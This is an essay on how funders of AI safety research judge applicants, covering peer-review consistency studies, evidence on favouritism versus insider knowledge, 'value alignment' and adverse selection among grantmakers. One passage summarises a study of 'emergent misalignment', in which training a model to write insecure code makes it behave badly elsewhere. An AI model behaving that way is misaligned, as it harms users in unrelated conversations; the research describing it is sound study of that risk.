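The evidence closest to AI safety comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. In 2014 its organisers sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) report that the committees disagreed about 43 of 166 papers, and that each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Judging these papers should have been easier than judging proposals, because the research was already done.

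Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, describe a larger version from 2021, with 882 papers. The committees disagreed about 23% of them, compared with the 35% we would expect if both had accepted papers at random at the same rate. Chance also provides a useful baseline for particular outcomes:

| What happened | Expected by chance | In 2021 |
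|---|---|---|
| One committee accepted a paper and the other rejected it, as a share of accepted papers | 77% | 51% |
| One committee rejected a paper and the other accepted it, as a share of rejected papers | 23% | 15% |
| One committee chose a paper for special prominence and the other did not, as a share of papers chosen | 97% | 89% |

Compared with chance, the committees cut reversals of both acceptances and rejections by about a third. They overturned a much smaller share of each other's rejections than of acceptances, only 15%, but this is largely because most papers fail. Two committees tossing coins weighted towards rejection would also agree on most rejections. The committees did much worse at choosing the best papers, where they improved on chance by only 8%. One chose 29 papers for prominence and the other chose 25, and they agreed on three.

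Seven years after the first experiment, Cortes and Lawrence counted citations for the 2014 submissions. Among accepted papers, reviewers' scores had no significant correlation with later citations (0.05). Among the rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was weak but real (0.22). One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the review process was "good for identifying poor papers, but poor for identifying good papers".

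The reviewers had also marked papers that seemed unusual or likely to have a major impact. Those marks predicted citations slightly (0.16), but the two committees agreed about them much less than about quality (0.27, compared with 0.55). This matters to a hits-based funder because it is looking for such papers.

### Why reviewers can reject well and rank badly

The studies seem to conflict partly because their reviewers had different tasks. Suppose a panel's average score equals an application's true quality on a ten-point scale plus a random error of typically about one point. When the panel compares a 3 with an 8, it will almost always prefer the 8. When it compares a 7.5 with an 8, it will prefer the 8 only about 64% of the time. The panel is equally accurate in both cases, but the second pair is harder to tell apart.

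How much reviewers appear to agree also depends on whether their scores or their funding decisions are compared. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, an application counted as fundable if it scored better than 2.0 on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Pairs of reviewers agreed about whether to fund 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top ones, even though their scores were further apart for the poorer ones. This can happen because scores of 3 and 5 both lead to rejection, while scores of 1.8 and 2.2 lead to opposite decisions.

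One apparent counterexample is *A retrospective analysis of the peer review*, which covers 50,727 applications to a European fellowship programme, most of them scored by three reviewers. All three scores were within ten points of each other for 25% of applications, while no two scores were that close for 12%. Final scores averaged 85 in the first group and 70 in the second, so reviewers seemed to agree most about the best work. But when the pass mark is high and many applicants are strong, a difference of ten points can easily determine who gets funded.

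Documents help a funder cut a long list of applicants to a short one. Defenders of personal trust are wrong if they mean that reading proposals is a waste of time, but they are right that it will often fail to identify the best of the strong applicants. A funder still needs some way to choose among those applicants. Personal trust is one option, but reviewers' poor results at this stage do not show that friends choose well, and trust has to do better than the lottery that Fang and colleagues proposed.

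### Safety experiments and safety theory

How much of this carries over to AI safety depends on the kind of work. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), an example of research with a measurable outcome, examines whether "emergent misalignment" is robust. This is the finding that training an AI model to do one narrow bad thing, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. To measure that behavior, the researchers ask a model questions and have a second model rate each answer from 0 ("totally misaligned") to 100 ("totally aligned"), with separate labels for refusals and irrelevant code.

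A reviewer could judge a proposal for such an experiment quite well. She could ask which models the applicants will train, how many times they will repeat each run and what they will compare the scores with. Afterwards, someone who had never met the applicants could run the same test. The scores still depend on the second model's judgment of what counts as aligned with human values, and its instructions require a number even when that judgment is uncertain. But a critic can change the instructions and check whether the result still holds.

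A mathematician can check whether the theorems in a theoretical alignment paper follow from its definitions, but may be unable to say whether those definitions capture anything that matters about real AI systems.

*An Alignment Journal* introduces a new academic journal for alignment research and promises fast review of foundational work that existing publications serve badly. One reader asked whether the journal would accept very speculative philosophy. The reader thought most key questions in alignment were philosophical, because they concern areas without basic concepts or data, but admitted that such papers would be especially hard to review. The reply was that this was a big question, and that someone who wanted to argue for including philosophy could compile a list of papers. This is sensible because people who cannot agree on a general standard can sometimes agree about examples.

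Nobody appears to have run a NeurIPS-style experiment in which two panels judge the same set of alignment proposals. A large funder could run one with its next open call and compare how much the panels agree on experimental and theoretical proposals. Until then, the idea that reviewers would agree less about theory is only a reasonable guess.

### What AI reviewers can add

AI systems could make expert review much cheaper. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, acts as an expert critic of alignment research. Another model reads a human alignment researcher's short proposal and writes a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment. Claude then critiques the plan in detail and gives it a score, which helps train the model that wrote the plan.

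A funder could use a critic like this to catch missing controls or a confused design. But the task is to work out how best to test a proposal that an expert has already written, and a funder has to decide earlier whether the proposal is worth testing. The task also covers only empirical work, where reviewers already have the most evidence to work with.

It would also be hard to show that an AI reviewer was good at the job. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) points out that low agreement between human reviewers limits how closely any other method can match them. Forscher and colleagues estimated that the average score of three reviewers has a reliability of 0.2. If so, even a system that measured each proposal's true quality perfectly would have an expected correlation of at most √0.2, or about 0.45, with that average. A funder who saw that figure might wrongly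 conclude that the system was mediocre.

AI also affects what applicants submit. In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026), "alignment" means similarity to research that people later published, not safety. The researchers trained a fairly small model to write proposals and asked experts to compare its proposals with ones based on published papers. The model's proposals won 25 comparisons, lost 25 and tied 10, and the experts were unanimous in only 5–12% of cases.

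If a small model can do this, a well-written proposal is now weaker evidence that the applicant thought of the idea or could carry it out. Funders therefore have more reason to learn about the applicant, by whatever means.

### Whether the field makes its own work hard to judge

People in AI safety may also have made their work harder to judge than it needs to be. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that the field has built a parallel system in which young researchers can get training and funding and publish their own results without dealing with outsiders. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, which pays for much of that system.

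In 2023, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, described the reasons safety researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing in ordinary machine learning venues. They said they did not know how to write such papers, they were too busy, and "all the people I want to talk to are already working with me." A researcher who gives the last reason loses little by leaving an idea half-explained if her funder is one of those people.

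Critics of personal trust can also argue that an applicant has less reason to write a paper if a grantmaker will accept an hour's conversation or a colleague's word instead. The next grantmaker then finds little to read, concludes that the field is hard to judge from documents, and asks a friend. Relying on acquaintance would therefore help create the conditions that seem to justify it. Alex Altair of Dovetail, an agent foundations group, told Transformer that it was much easier to take on someone he already knew than to vet an unknown applicant. His choice is reasonable for a small team, but an applicant who sees many people choosing this way will put effort into meeting them.

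Outsiders can also catch mistakes that insiders miss. Transformer reports complaints from researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. They say that newcomers who study the inner workings of AI models tend to reinvent existing methods because they don't engage with the older field. A reviewer from that field could quickly point this out, but a grantmaker who has read the same work as the applicant might not notice it.

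Safety researchers reply that academic review is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety group Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people who expect AI to match human abilities within two years may feel they have no time to stand around writing. Reviewing is also unpaid and tedious, and Transformer reports that overworked academics increasingly leave it to ChatGPT.

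They can also argue, as Braben did, that academic reviewers dismiss unusual ideas. Krueger says that until quite recently most academics considered alignment "very fringe". A funder who waited for their approval in 2010 would have funded almost nothing in the field and missed work that many of those academics now take seriously. The low agreement at NeurIPS about which papers might have a major impact also supports this argument.

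The objection about speed is a strong argument against making applicants wait for a journal's verdict, but a much weaker one against asking them to write down what they did. Most grants last longer than three months, so a researcher could usually get outside comments before applying for more money. Many researchers already post their work on LessWrong or its stricter offshoot, the Alignment Forum, where readers respond quickly. Anyone can read those posts, but a machine learning professor may not know the vocabulary, and full membership of the Alignment Forum depends on earning the trust of existing members.

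The founders of the alignment journal blame the shortage of review less on secretive authors than on poor rewards for reviewers. They plan to pay reviewers and have one reviewer write a public summary of each accepted paper's strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work. They also aim to make the best results understandable to funders and researchers in neighbouring fields. A funder could learn from such a summary why experts disagreed, which a score or an acceptance would not show. The summaries would be most useful for judging applicants who have already finished some research, and of little use for judging a newcomer with only a proposal.

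The critics are largely right that experimental safety researchers make their own work hard to judge. If they publish their methods and data, strangers can check most of what matters. Theorists could also make their work easier to judge, for instance by stating in their applications which problem a definition should solve and what would persuade them to abandon it. A grantmaker could then compare a stranger with someone she has argued with for six years, but experts could still disagree about whether the problem was worth solving.

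## Whether knowing an applicant informs or misleads

When two alignment theorists look equally good on paper, a grantmaker may turn to what she knows of them personally. If she has argued with one of them for six years, those arguments could make her choice more accurate, but her fondness for that theorist could make it less so. Both could happen at once, so we begin with a small model that separates the two effects.

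### A model with two equally good groups

Suppose applicants' true quality, *q*, is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Half of the applicants are strangers to the grantmaker and half are acquaintances, and the two groups are equally good.

The grantmaker never sees *q* itself. For a stranger, she sees a review score, which equals *q* plus a random error with a variance of 4. For an acquaintance, she has her own impression, which equals *q* plus a random error with a variance of only 1. Very high scores are rarer than average ones and usually owe something to luck, so she should shrink each score towards 0. The best estimate is

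estimate of *q* = score / (1 + error variance).

She therefore divides a stranger's score by 5 and an acquaintance's by 2.

She funds anyone whose estimated quality is at least 0.8, which we can think of as what the money would achieve elsewhere. A stranger needs a score of 4.0 to qualify, while an acquaintance needs 1.6. Strangers' scores vary more, but not enough to make up for the higher score they need, so about 3.7% of strangers pass, compared with 12.9% of acquaintances.

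So far the grantmaker has been completely fair. Now suppose she likes her acquaintances and unknowingly adds 0.5 to her impression of each one. An acquaintance whose accurate score would be 1.1 gets 1.6 and passes, although his expected quality is only 1.1 / 2 = 0.55. About 21.8% of acquaintances now receive a grant.

| | Strangers | Acquaintances, fair grantmaker | Acquaintances, biased grantmaker |
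|---|---|---|---|
| Share who receive a grant | 3.7% | 12.9% | 21.8% |
| Expected quality of the weakest grantee | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Average quality of all grantees | 0.98 | 1.15 | 0.95 |
| Total gain over the bar, per 100 applicants | 0.7 | 4.6 | 3.4 |

If equal numbers of strangers and acquaintances apply, the fair grantmaker gives 78% of her grants to acquaintances and the biased one gives them 86%. So a funder can give most of its grants to people it knows without favouring them, even if they are only half of its applicants.

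The grantees' average results can also mislead. The acquaintances the fair grantmaker funds do better on average than the strangers she funds, so she may wrongly conclude that the people she knows are more talented. The biased grantmaker's two groups do almost equally well, so she may wrongly conclude that she treated them alike. Her bias is clear only among the weakest grantees in each group, which is why economists who study discrimination try to compare people right at the cutoff.

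The fair grantmaker still leaves strangers at a serious disadvantage. About 21% of each group have a true quality above 0.8. She funds roughly 41% of these good acquaintances but only 10% of the good strangers. She is already impartial, so a good stranger who misses out needs her to have better evidence about him. If she averaged four independent reviews, the error variance would fall from 4 to 1, and he would have the same chance as an acquaintance. In practice she would need more than four, because reviewers in the same field share some of its mistakes.

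Poor information about strangers hurts their chances only because the bar is high. If the grantmaker funded everyone whose estimated quality was above −0.8, she would fund about 96% of strangers but only 87% of acquaintances, because she would know which acquaintances were weak.

A hits-based funder has a further reason to take chances on strangers. If a grantmaker estimates the quality of a stranger and an acquaintance at 0.8 each, she is less sure about the stranger, who is therefore more likely to be much better or much worse than she expects. The stranger has a 2.9% chance of having a true quality above 2.5, compared with 0.8% for the acquaintance. If most of the good comes from people above that level, the stranger is the better bet. Karnofsky used the importance of rare successes to defend taking advice and proposals from friends, but their importance can also count against preferring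 friends.

However, the biased grantmaker in the model still does better by using what she knows about her acquaintances. The last row of the table shows the total amount by which the grantees' quality exceeds the bar. If she judged her acquaintances only by the noisy review, her gain from them would fall from 3.4 to 0.7 per 100 applicants. She would do better to treat them as strangers only if the bonus she gives them exceeded about 0.85. These figures depend on the error variances, which are only illustrative. We need data to find out whether real evaluators know enough about their acquaintances to outweigh their bias.

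### Reviewers who know the work

Favouritism and good information can both raise an acquaintance's chances, so they are hard to distinguish using funding rates alone. But favouritism helps strong and weak acquaintances alike, while information helps the strong ones and hurts the weak ones. Li (2013), in *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, used this difference to separate the two in 93,558 applications for ordinary NIH project grants between 1992 and 2005.

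Li, an economist, counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. To measure an application's quality, Li looked for the applicant's papers on the same topic published within a year of the review, and counted their later citations. This works for rejected applications too, because applicants for these grants often propose research they have nearly finished. It also largely avoids crediting the grant for the papers, since a grant is unlikely to have paid for work published so soon.

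Good scientists tend to be cited by more reviewers, so a simple comparison would confuse closeness with quality. Li therefore compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers. Some reviewers were permanent committee members, who serve for four years, and others were temporary. The two groups had similar scientific records, but permanent members had more influence, partly because each usually assessed eight to ten applications, while a temporary member assessed only one or two. If two applicants had each been cited by one reviewer, the one cited by a permanent member had a more influential reviewer who knew their work and could support or criticise it.

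Each additional permanent reviewer who was close to an applicant raised the applicant's chance of funding by 0.7 percentage points, from an average of about 21%. Li attributed 0.5 points of this to bias, about as much as an applicant would gain from improving the application by a quarter of a standard deviation. But committees also responded over 50% more strongly to an application's quality when a permanent member was close to the applicant, so weak applicants could lose by having a reviewer who knew their work.

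To weigh the two effects, Li simulated what would have happened if committees had treated close applicants like any others. About 2,500 decisions would have changed, and 4.5% fewer applicants with close permanent reviewers would have received grants. Overall, the funded projects would have produced 2–3% fewer citations and publications. So the NIH's reviewers were like the grantmaker in the model, who is biased but still does better by using what she knows.

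The advantage is small, though. The published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017), says only that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias. The committees also differed from one another by far more than this advantage. The bottom quarter to third were less likely to fund better applications, perhaps because they favoured something other than citations, such as giving new investigators a start. A funder may therefore gain more by finding out which of its grantmakers have good judgment than by deciding whether to let them assess people whose work they know.

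Measuring quality by citations could also hide some bias. If a whole field overrates its established members, it will both fund and cite them, so the funding will look justified. Li's comparison reduces this problem, because both applicants are cited by the same number of reviewers. But it would not show whether the committee and the field were wrong about the same topics, which would be a serious limitation in alignment theory.

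Li also worked out in theory what a committee should do if it knows that a reviewer is partial to his own area. If his partiality is mild, the committee does best to follow his advice, even though it will fund a few weak applications as a result. If his partiality is strong enough, the committee should ignore his advice about that area, and it then loses the benefit of his knowledge. A donor who defers to a grantmaker is in a similar position. If the donor thinks the grantmaker would praise any friend, she can't convince him when a friend really is exceptional.

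Some AI safety grantmakers know applicants as Li's reviewers did, through their work. Someone who has tried to build on an alignment theorist's definition has learned something about whether it works, even if they have never met her. But the NIH bars an applicant's advisers, co-authors and colleagues from discussing the application or voting on it, so Li could not measure how well they would have judged it. Li's estimates were also too imprecise to show whether a reviewer close to their work made any difference for scientists who had never held an NIH grant. Reviewers who have cited a newcomer's papers may know the senior co-author's work much better than the newcomer's. AI safety has many newcomers, and funders need extra information about them most.

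Relying on inside knowledge can discourage outsiders, even when that knowledge is useful. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li gave the example of a student from a minority or at a rural institution who sees a "very clubby" field and decides not to enter it. Li's simulation could not capture this loss, because people who never enter a field don't submit applications.

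### Examiners, advisers and co-authors

Spain's system for promoting academics allowed the personal ties that the NIH excludes. Candidates took centralized exams, and evaluators were assigned to committees at random, so chance decided whether a candidate faced her own doctoral adviser or a stranger. This let Zinovyeva and Bagues (2015), in *The Role of Connections in Academic Promotions*, compare candidates who knew an evaluator on their committee with similar candidates who did not.

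Candidates were significantly more likely to win promotion when an evaluator knew them. Having an adviser or co-author on the committee helped about as much as a research record one standard deviation better. A weaker tie, such as having an evaluator who had examined the candidate's doctoral thesis, helped about a quarter as much.

In a working paper, Zinovyeva and Bagues (2013) reported that candidates who won promotion with the help of a weak tie were more productive afterwards than other promoted candidates. Those with a strong tie had significantly worse research records both before and after the exam. The economists concluded that information mattered more than bias when the tie was weak, and that bias mattered more when the evaluator was an adviser, colleague or co-author.

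The result for strong ties suggests a large amount of favouritism. In the model, a fair grantmaker's acquaintances do better on average than the strangers she funds, because she can tell which acquaintances are good. They do worse only if the bonus she gives them exceeds about 0.44. Advisers and co-authors had plenty of information, so if they had been fair, the people they helped should have done better than other successful candidates, but those people did worse. The result for weak ties fits a well-informed evaluator, but it doesn't rule out a small bonus.

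A defender of the advisers could reply that universities also want good teachers and helpful colleagues, and that an adviser may know which candidates have these qualities, which their papers would not show. This objection is reasonable for a university but weaker for a funder that is paying for research.

These results count against the view that a grantmaker should trust her judgment of someone more the longer they have worked together. An adviser who has supervised a student for years almost certainly knows more about her than an examiner who has read her thesis and questioned her about it. But the adviser may feel loyal to her, and his own reputation gains if she succeeds. In Spain, advisers' extra knowledge did not make up for their favouritism. An adviser might still provide excellent evidence about a student if someone with less to gain made the decision.

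The Spanish ties resemble those in AI safety more than the NIH's do, since AI safety grantmakers have often worked or lived with applicants. But a Spanish evaluator voted on the career of a colleague in his own profession, from whom he might later want a favour in return. A grantmaker who doesn't do research has less to gain from a grateful applicant, although she may care just as much about keeping a friend.

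### Ties that carry no information

People from the same town may like each other without knowing anything about each other's research. If such a tie affects a scientific decision, the effect is hard to explain as better information. In *Social ties and favoritism in Chinese science*, Fisman, Shi and colleagues (2018) looked for such an effect in elections to the Chinese Academies of Sciences and Engineering.

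Existing members and universities nominate the candidates, and all members vote. Kudo (2018) explains in *科学の世界の「えこひいき」* ("Favouritism in the world of science") that each field also has a standing committee of about 20 members, who can use their position to influence the vote. Universities compete to employ academy members because having more of them attracts more research money. Fisman and colleagues put the increase at about $9.5 million a year for a new member's institution.

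A candidate with a hometown tie to someone on the selection committee was 39% more likely to win election. Such a tie would raise a 10% chance to about 14%. The whole effect came from the stage that involved an in-person meeting.

Elected candidates with a hometown tie to a committee member were only half as likely to have a high-impact publication as elected candidates without one. As with the Spanish advisers, this is the opposite of what we would expect if the tie had helped committees find better scientists, for instance by letting members learn about candidates through friends of friends. High-impact papers are a poor measure of some engineers' achievements, so the figure may exaggerate how much weaker these candidates were. But this would explain the gap only if engineers without many papers were especially likely to have a hometown tie.

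*Gender-specific favoritism in science* (Bao and Huang, 2024) studied more than a decade of elections to China's leading academies. It found that sharing a hometown, college or employer with a recruiter could help men more than women, so women needed greater scientific achievements to be elected. A funder that relies on personal ties might disadvantage women in the same way, even if its grantmakers knew equal numbers of men and women.

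Ties can also hurt a candidate. *Social Ties and the Selection of China's Political Elite* (Fisman, Shi and colleagues, 2020) found that sharing a hometown or college with a Politburo member lowered a candidate's chances of joining the Politburo by 5–9 percentage points, possibly because members of the same faction compete with each other. A grantmaker who also does research might similarly be too hard on an applicant working on the same problem.

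The hometown result has little bearing on a grantmaker who has spent years discussing an applicant's ideas. It is more relevant to one who likes an applicant because they went to the same university or know the same people, and mistakes this for knowing him. From laboratory studies of liking, we would expect that grantmaker to inflate some ratings. The Chinese elections show that experienced scientists can make the same mistake when the decision is important.

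The finding about the in-person stage is harder to apply. NIH reviewers also meet in person, and they made some use of what they knew. But anyone with a close personal tie to an applicant has to stay out of the discussion, and the other reviewers score the application anonymously afterward. A funder that discusses applicants in a meeting could copy both rules.

### Neighbours who rank each other

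The best evidence that acquaintances have valuable information comes from small businesses in India. Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2022), in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information*, tested whether people could predict which of their neighbours would make the best use of a cash grant. Similarly, a grantmaker wants to know how much more an applicant would achieve with the money, which may have little to do with how successful the applicant already is.

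Hussam and colleagues ran the experiment with 1,345 entrepreneurs in Amravati, a city in Maharashtra. They put each entrepreneur in a group with their nearest neighbours, usually about five people in all. The members ranked one another on current profits, on how much their profits would grow if they had more money to invest, and on various other characteristics. The researchers then gave $100 grants to a third of the entrepreneurs, chosen at random.

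Grants were assigned at random, so the researchers could compare highly ranked entrepreneurs who received $100 with highly ranked ones who did not, and attribute any difference in profits to the money. Without random assignment, the neighbours might have seemed to predict well just by naming people whose businesses were already growing.

On average, a $100 grant raised an entrepreneur's monthly profits by $9.40, a return of 9.4%. Hussam and colleagues estimated a monthly return of 24–30% for entrepreneurs whose neighbours had ranked them in the top third. In a 2020 version of the paper, they noted that they could not rule out a return of zero for the middle and bottom thirds. The neighbours had evidently identified most of the people for whom the money made a difference.

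According to VoxDev's *Allocating capital to microentrepreneurs through community surveys in India*, the researchers could have more than tripled business growth by using the rankings instead of a lottery. The published estimates imply growth 2.6 to 3.2 times as high, so the claim holds only at the upper end of that range. Even the lower figure is far larger than any effect Li found at the NIH.

Two other economists, Masetto and Ubfal (2023), reproduced the main findings in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs*. They found one minor coding error, which did not change the conclusions. The results also held when they treated extreme values differently and divided the rankings into quarters instead of thirds.

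In another part of the experiment, the researchers told half of the entrepreneurs that their rankings would influence who received a grant. This half favoured themselves, their friends and their family, and their rankings were less accurate. They knew as much about their neighbours as the other half did, so the difference must have come from what they chose to report. If only an applicant's friends can judge him well, a funder may get less accurate answers if it tells them why it is asking.

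The favouritism nearly disappeared when the researchers paid people for accurate rankings, VoxDev reports. The rankings were also more accurate when people had to give them in public, according to a summary of the 2016 version by Hussam, Rigol and Roth. The neighbours' feelings about one another hadn't changed, but they now had a reason to say what they believed, which suggests that much of the favouritism was deliberate. A payment might do less to correct a grantmaker who sincerely overrates a friend, since she already thinks she is being accurate.

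In AI safety, grantmakers, referees and applicants nearly always know that a grant depends on what they say, so they are in the same position as the half who favoured their friends. They are rarely paid to be accurate, as some people in the study were. A colleague who recommends a friend for a $100,000 grant loses little if the project fails two years later, especially if nobody remembers who recommended it.

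The experiment also doesn't test the hardest choice in AI safety grantmaking, which is between an applicant the grantmaker knows and one she doesn't. The entrepreneurs ranked only people they knew. A grantmaker who ranks her ten friends correctly may still be wrong to prefer the fourth-best to someone she has never met.

### Which kinds of knowledge grantmakers have

Knowing the person helped evaluators most when they had seen the relevant work for themselves and had little to gain from a particular answer. Thesis examiners had read the candidate's research, and neighbours in Amravati could see how the others ran their businesses. Chinese academicians from the same town as a candidate may have seen nothing relevant. Spanish advisers had seen a great deal, but they also had reasons to want their students to succeed.

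The Long-Term Future Fund's 2019 grants involved several of these kinds of tie. The researchers whose enthusiasm for Alex Turner's work swayed Habryka were a little like the thesis examiners. Zhu and Anand Srinivasan, former business partners, were more like co-authors, and Habryka recommended a housemate, Connor Flexman. A donor who took the Spanish results seriously would have wanted someone less involved to look especially carefully at the grants to Srinivasan and Flexman, though those results are averages and don't show that either grant was a mistake.

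These settings also had more people judging each applicant than Coefficient Giving does, which limited the damage one person's favouritism could do. A typical NIH meeting had about 30 reviewers, up to three of whom had assessed the application beforehand, and several neighbours ranked each entrepreneur in Amravati. At Coefficient Giving, two people typically decide on a grant, so a single friendship can matter much more.

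The two-theorist case falls between the thesis examiner and the adviser. The grantmaker has argued about the research itself with the theorist she knows, and has seen that theorist abandon two approaches, which an examiner would want to know. After six years the two may also be friends, and if the grantmaker encouraged the theorist to pursue the idea, she has some of an adviser's pride in it. She could partly separate her evidence from her friendship and pride by writing down what she has seen the theorist do and asking whether a colleague who disliked the theorist would find it impressive.

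A grantmaker will find it much harder to learn whether she was right. The economists could separate knowledge from favouritism only because they could later measure outcomes such as citations, papers or monthly profits. The neighbours in Amravati had probably also learned from outcomes, by watching businesses grow or fail over several years. With practice, a grantmaker may get better at judging experimental researchers too, but in alignment theory she could spend ten years getting to know people without improving at choosing whom to fund.

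## Whether shared values should count in an applicant's favour

After six years of arguments, the grantmaker knows how well the theorist does research, but also what she hopes to achieve, how worried she is about AI, and how she behaves when a result embarrasses her. Grantmakers often sum up this personal knowledge by saying that someone has good values or is "value-aligned", the phrase Open Philanthropy used for OpenAI's leaders in 2017.

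Carla Zoe Cremer drew on five years' experience of effective altruism to criticize the idea of value alignment in *Objections to value alignment between effective altruists* (2020). She could not find a concise definition in the movement's public writing. Depending on the author, a value-aligned person might support the movement, share its worldview or work on the problems it considered most important. She concluded that people counted as value-aligned once they had adopted enough of the movement's norms, including its methods, priorities, diet and memes. *What actually is “value-alignment”?* criticizes effective altruists for rarely using the term just for people dedicated to doing the most good, and usually using it for people who accept a package of philosophical, political and methodological views.

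### Four things that "good values" can mean

A funder who says an applicant has "good values" may mean that the applicant is honest, takes care to avoid harm, wants the same outcome as the funder, or shares the funder's beliefs about AI risk. An applicant can have any of these qualities without the others, and the funder needs some of them more than others.

Every funder needs researchers to be honest, because one who hides failures or invents data wastes the grant and misleads anyone who builds on the work. Knowing an applicant for a long time gives a grantmaker some evidence of honesty. For example, the grantmaker has seen the theorist drop two approaches that she could have kept defending. But a dishonest researcher has good reason to behave well in front of a funder, so a former employer or junior colleague may know more about an applicant's honesty than a friend who awards grants.

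A researcher who cares about avoiding harm thinks about how others could misuse her results, and asks for advice before doing anything she cannot undo. How much this matters to a funder depends on the work. A mistaken definition of a goal will probably hurt nobody, but a careless test of whether an AI model can help build a weapon could hurt people. A funder who knows the researcher may have seen her hold back a dangerous result, but an applicant the funder has never met can show some of the same judgment in a written proposal. In its *Request for Proposals* for work on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, Coefficient Giving asked whether applicants had identified the main ways their project could fail or do damage, and wanted them to prioritize the risks instead of listing every possible one.

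A researcher shares the funder's goals if she mainly wants to prevent an AI catastrophe rather than, say, to become a professor. Funders can often do without this, because a useful theorem is still useful if a mathematician proved it to impress her department. Shared goals matter more when the researcher chooses her own problems, because she may otherwise choose whatever impresses hiring committees. Her friends hear what she says about her goals, but she could say it without meaning it, so they learn more if they see her turn down a well-paid job.

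Beliefs about AI risk concern facts and predictions, such as how soon AI will match human abilities and which research would make it safer. A funder has the weakest reason to require agreement on these beliefs, because its own may be wrong. A funder who knows an applicant learns these beliefs quickly, but could learn a stranger's just as quickly from a page of their writing.

Agreement is easier to discover than honesty, although a funder needs honesty more. Two people can learn within ten minutes at a party that they both expect human-level AI by 2030, but not whether either would admit to a failed experiment. Cremer notes that people tend to like those who resemble them. A grantmaker may think she trusts an applicant's character when she has mostly noticed that they agree with her.

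### What a contract cannot secure

An applicant's values matter most when a grant is unrestricted. Suppose a theorist receives two years' salary and finds after three months that her main idea does not work. She could say so and start on something better, or she could spend the other 21 months writing papers that make the idea look promising. The funder could demand quarterly reports, but she could write those in either case, and no contract can require good alignment theory if experts cannot agree on what that is.

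Linch Zhang, a volunteer and occasional contractor for the Long-Term Future Fund, describes a similar problem in *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (2023). An applicant had already received one grant from the fund. That grant had produced no results, not even negative ones, and the applicant had not explained why.

Coefficient Giving holds requests for unrestricted money to a higher standard than requests for particular projects. It expects applicants' plans to stay close to work they have already done well. This lets the funder rely on a track record instead of its impression of people's values, but it excludes newcomers. It also discourages changes of direction, though unrestricted money is useful in large part because it allows them.

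Values also matter because safety research can do harm. A method that makes AI systems follow instructions more reliably could make them more useful to criminals and more profitable to build. *What just happened?* argues that no widely used definition of alignment research now identifies work that is robustly good for the world. Zhang gives the example of an application with plenty of buzzwords and a few endorsements from the community. After reading it carefully, the fund's managers could not see how the work differed from ordinary research on making AI more capable.

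A researcher can also do harm later with what she has learned. *casebash's Shortform* discusses this risk after three people from the same organisation became involved in a start-up that casebash expected to speed up AI development. casebash argued that organisations that forecast or evaluate AI benefit from hiring people with different views, because this counters bias. But colleagues can share information freely, casebash added, only if those who are less worried about AI don't use it to profit from the AI boom. This is a reason to want people who will handle information responsibly, whatever they believe about the risk. An employer could ask applicants directly to commit to this.

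### Adverse selection and private information

Sometimes a grantmaker knows something about an applicant that no proposal would mention. In one of Zhang's examples, an application looked promising, but another manager at the fund had heard rumours about the applicant. Zhang investigated and found problems serious enough to decide against recommending the grant. Zhang's examples of such problems are credible evidence of plagiarism, faked data, broken contracts and harm to people at work.

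The applicant could then send the same proposal to a new donor, who would see only what had looked promising. This is adverse selection, in which the opportunities left for a newcomer are worse than they look because better-informed people have already turned them down.

Suppose 100 proposals look equally good on paper, but 20 of the applicants have a serious hidden problem. A well-informed funder supports 72 of the 80 sound applicants and only 4 of the other 20. Of the 24 applicants left, 16 have the hidden problem, so a new donor who picks one at random has a two-thirds chance of picking badly, up from one in five at the start. If the first funder could afford only 20 grants and gave them all to sound applicants, the new donor's chance of picking badly would be one in four. A rejection is therefore a much worse sign when funders have plenty of money.

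Zhang reports that several donors told another manager they had funded projects because they were confident the fund would do so, and they could act faster. The fund had already rejected some of these projects.

Stein-Perlman (2026), in *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, warns new grantmakers that rating a project higher than their peers do is evidence that they are overrating it. A hits-based funder cannot fully follow this advice, because it expects most people to underrate the best opportunities, so it needs to know why others said no. Every funder should care if they found that the applicant had faked data, but a funder who shares the applicant's views on AI learns little from a rejection based on disagreement with those views.

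Zhang points out that other funders may never have seen the application, or may have rejected it for good reasons, bad reasons or reasons that don't matter to the newcomer. Newcomers usually can't tell which of these happened. Funders seldom publish their reasons, partly because some of their information may be confidential. Public criticism could also put off promising applicants and lead other funders to copy a subjective judgment.

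A donor who knows people at the fund can ask them privately about an applicant she has never met. This is an advantage of personal ties, but it comes from ties between funders and doesn't require the donor to know the applicant.

Secrecy also lets false rumours persist, because applicants cannot refute accusations they have not heard. While looking into minor concerns about an applicant's history, Zhang learned that another grantmaker had already funded the person, apparently without the same checks. Zhang later followed up and was reasonably sure that none of the concerns had come true. If the other grantmaker had also held back, nobody would have found out that the caution was unnecessary.

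Most rejections have nothing to do with misconduct. Zhang says funders mainly reject projects because they don't expect the results to justify the cost. Perhaps the most common reason among Zhang's examples is that an earlier grant produced mediocre results. If donors treat every rejection as a sign of hidden misconduct, they will wrong many people whose work was merely average.

A funder can respond to a rumour by looking for evidence it can check, such as a paper that contains a copied passage. It can often tell the applicant about the accusation without revealing who made it. If only one person could have known about the alleged conduct, the funder must either expose that person or judge the applicant without hearing their side.

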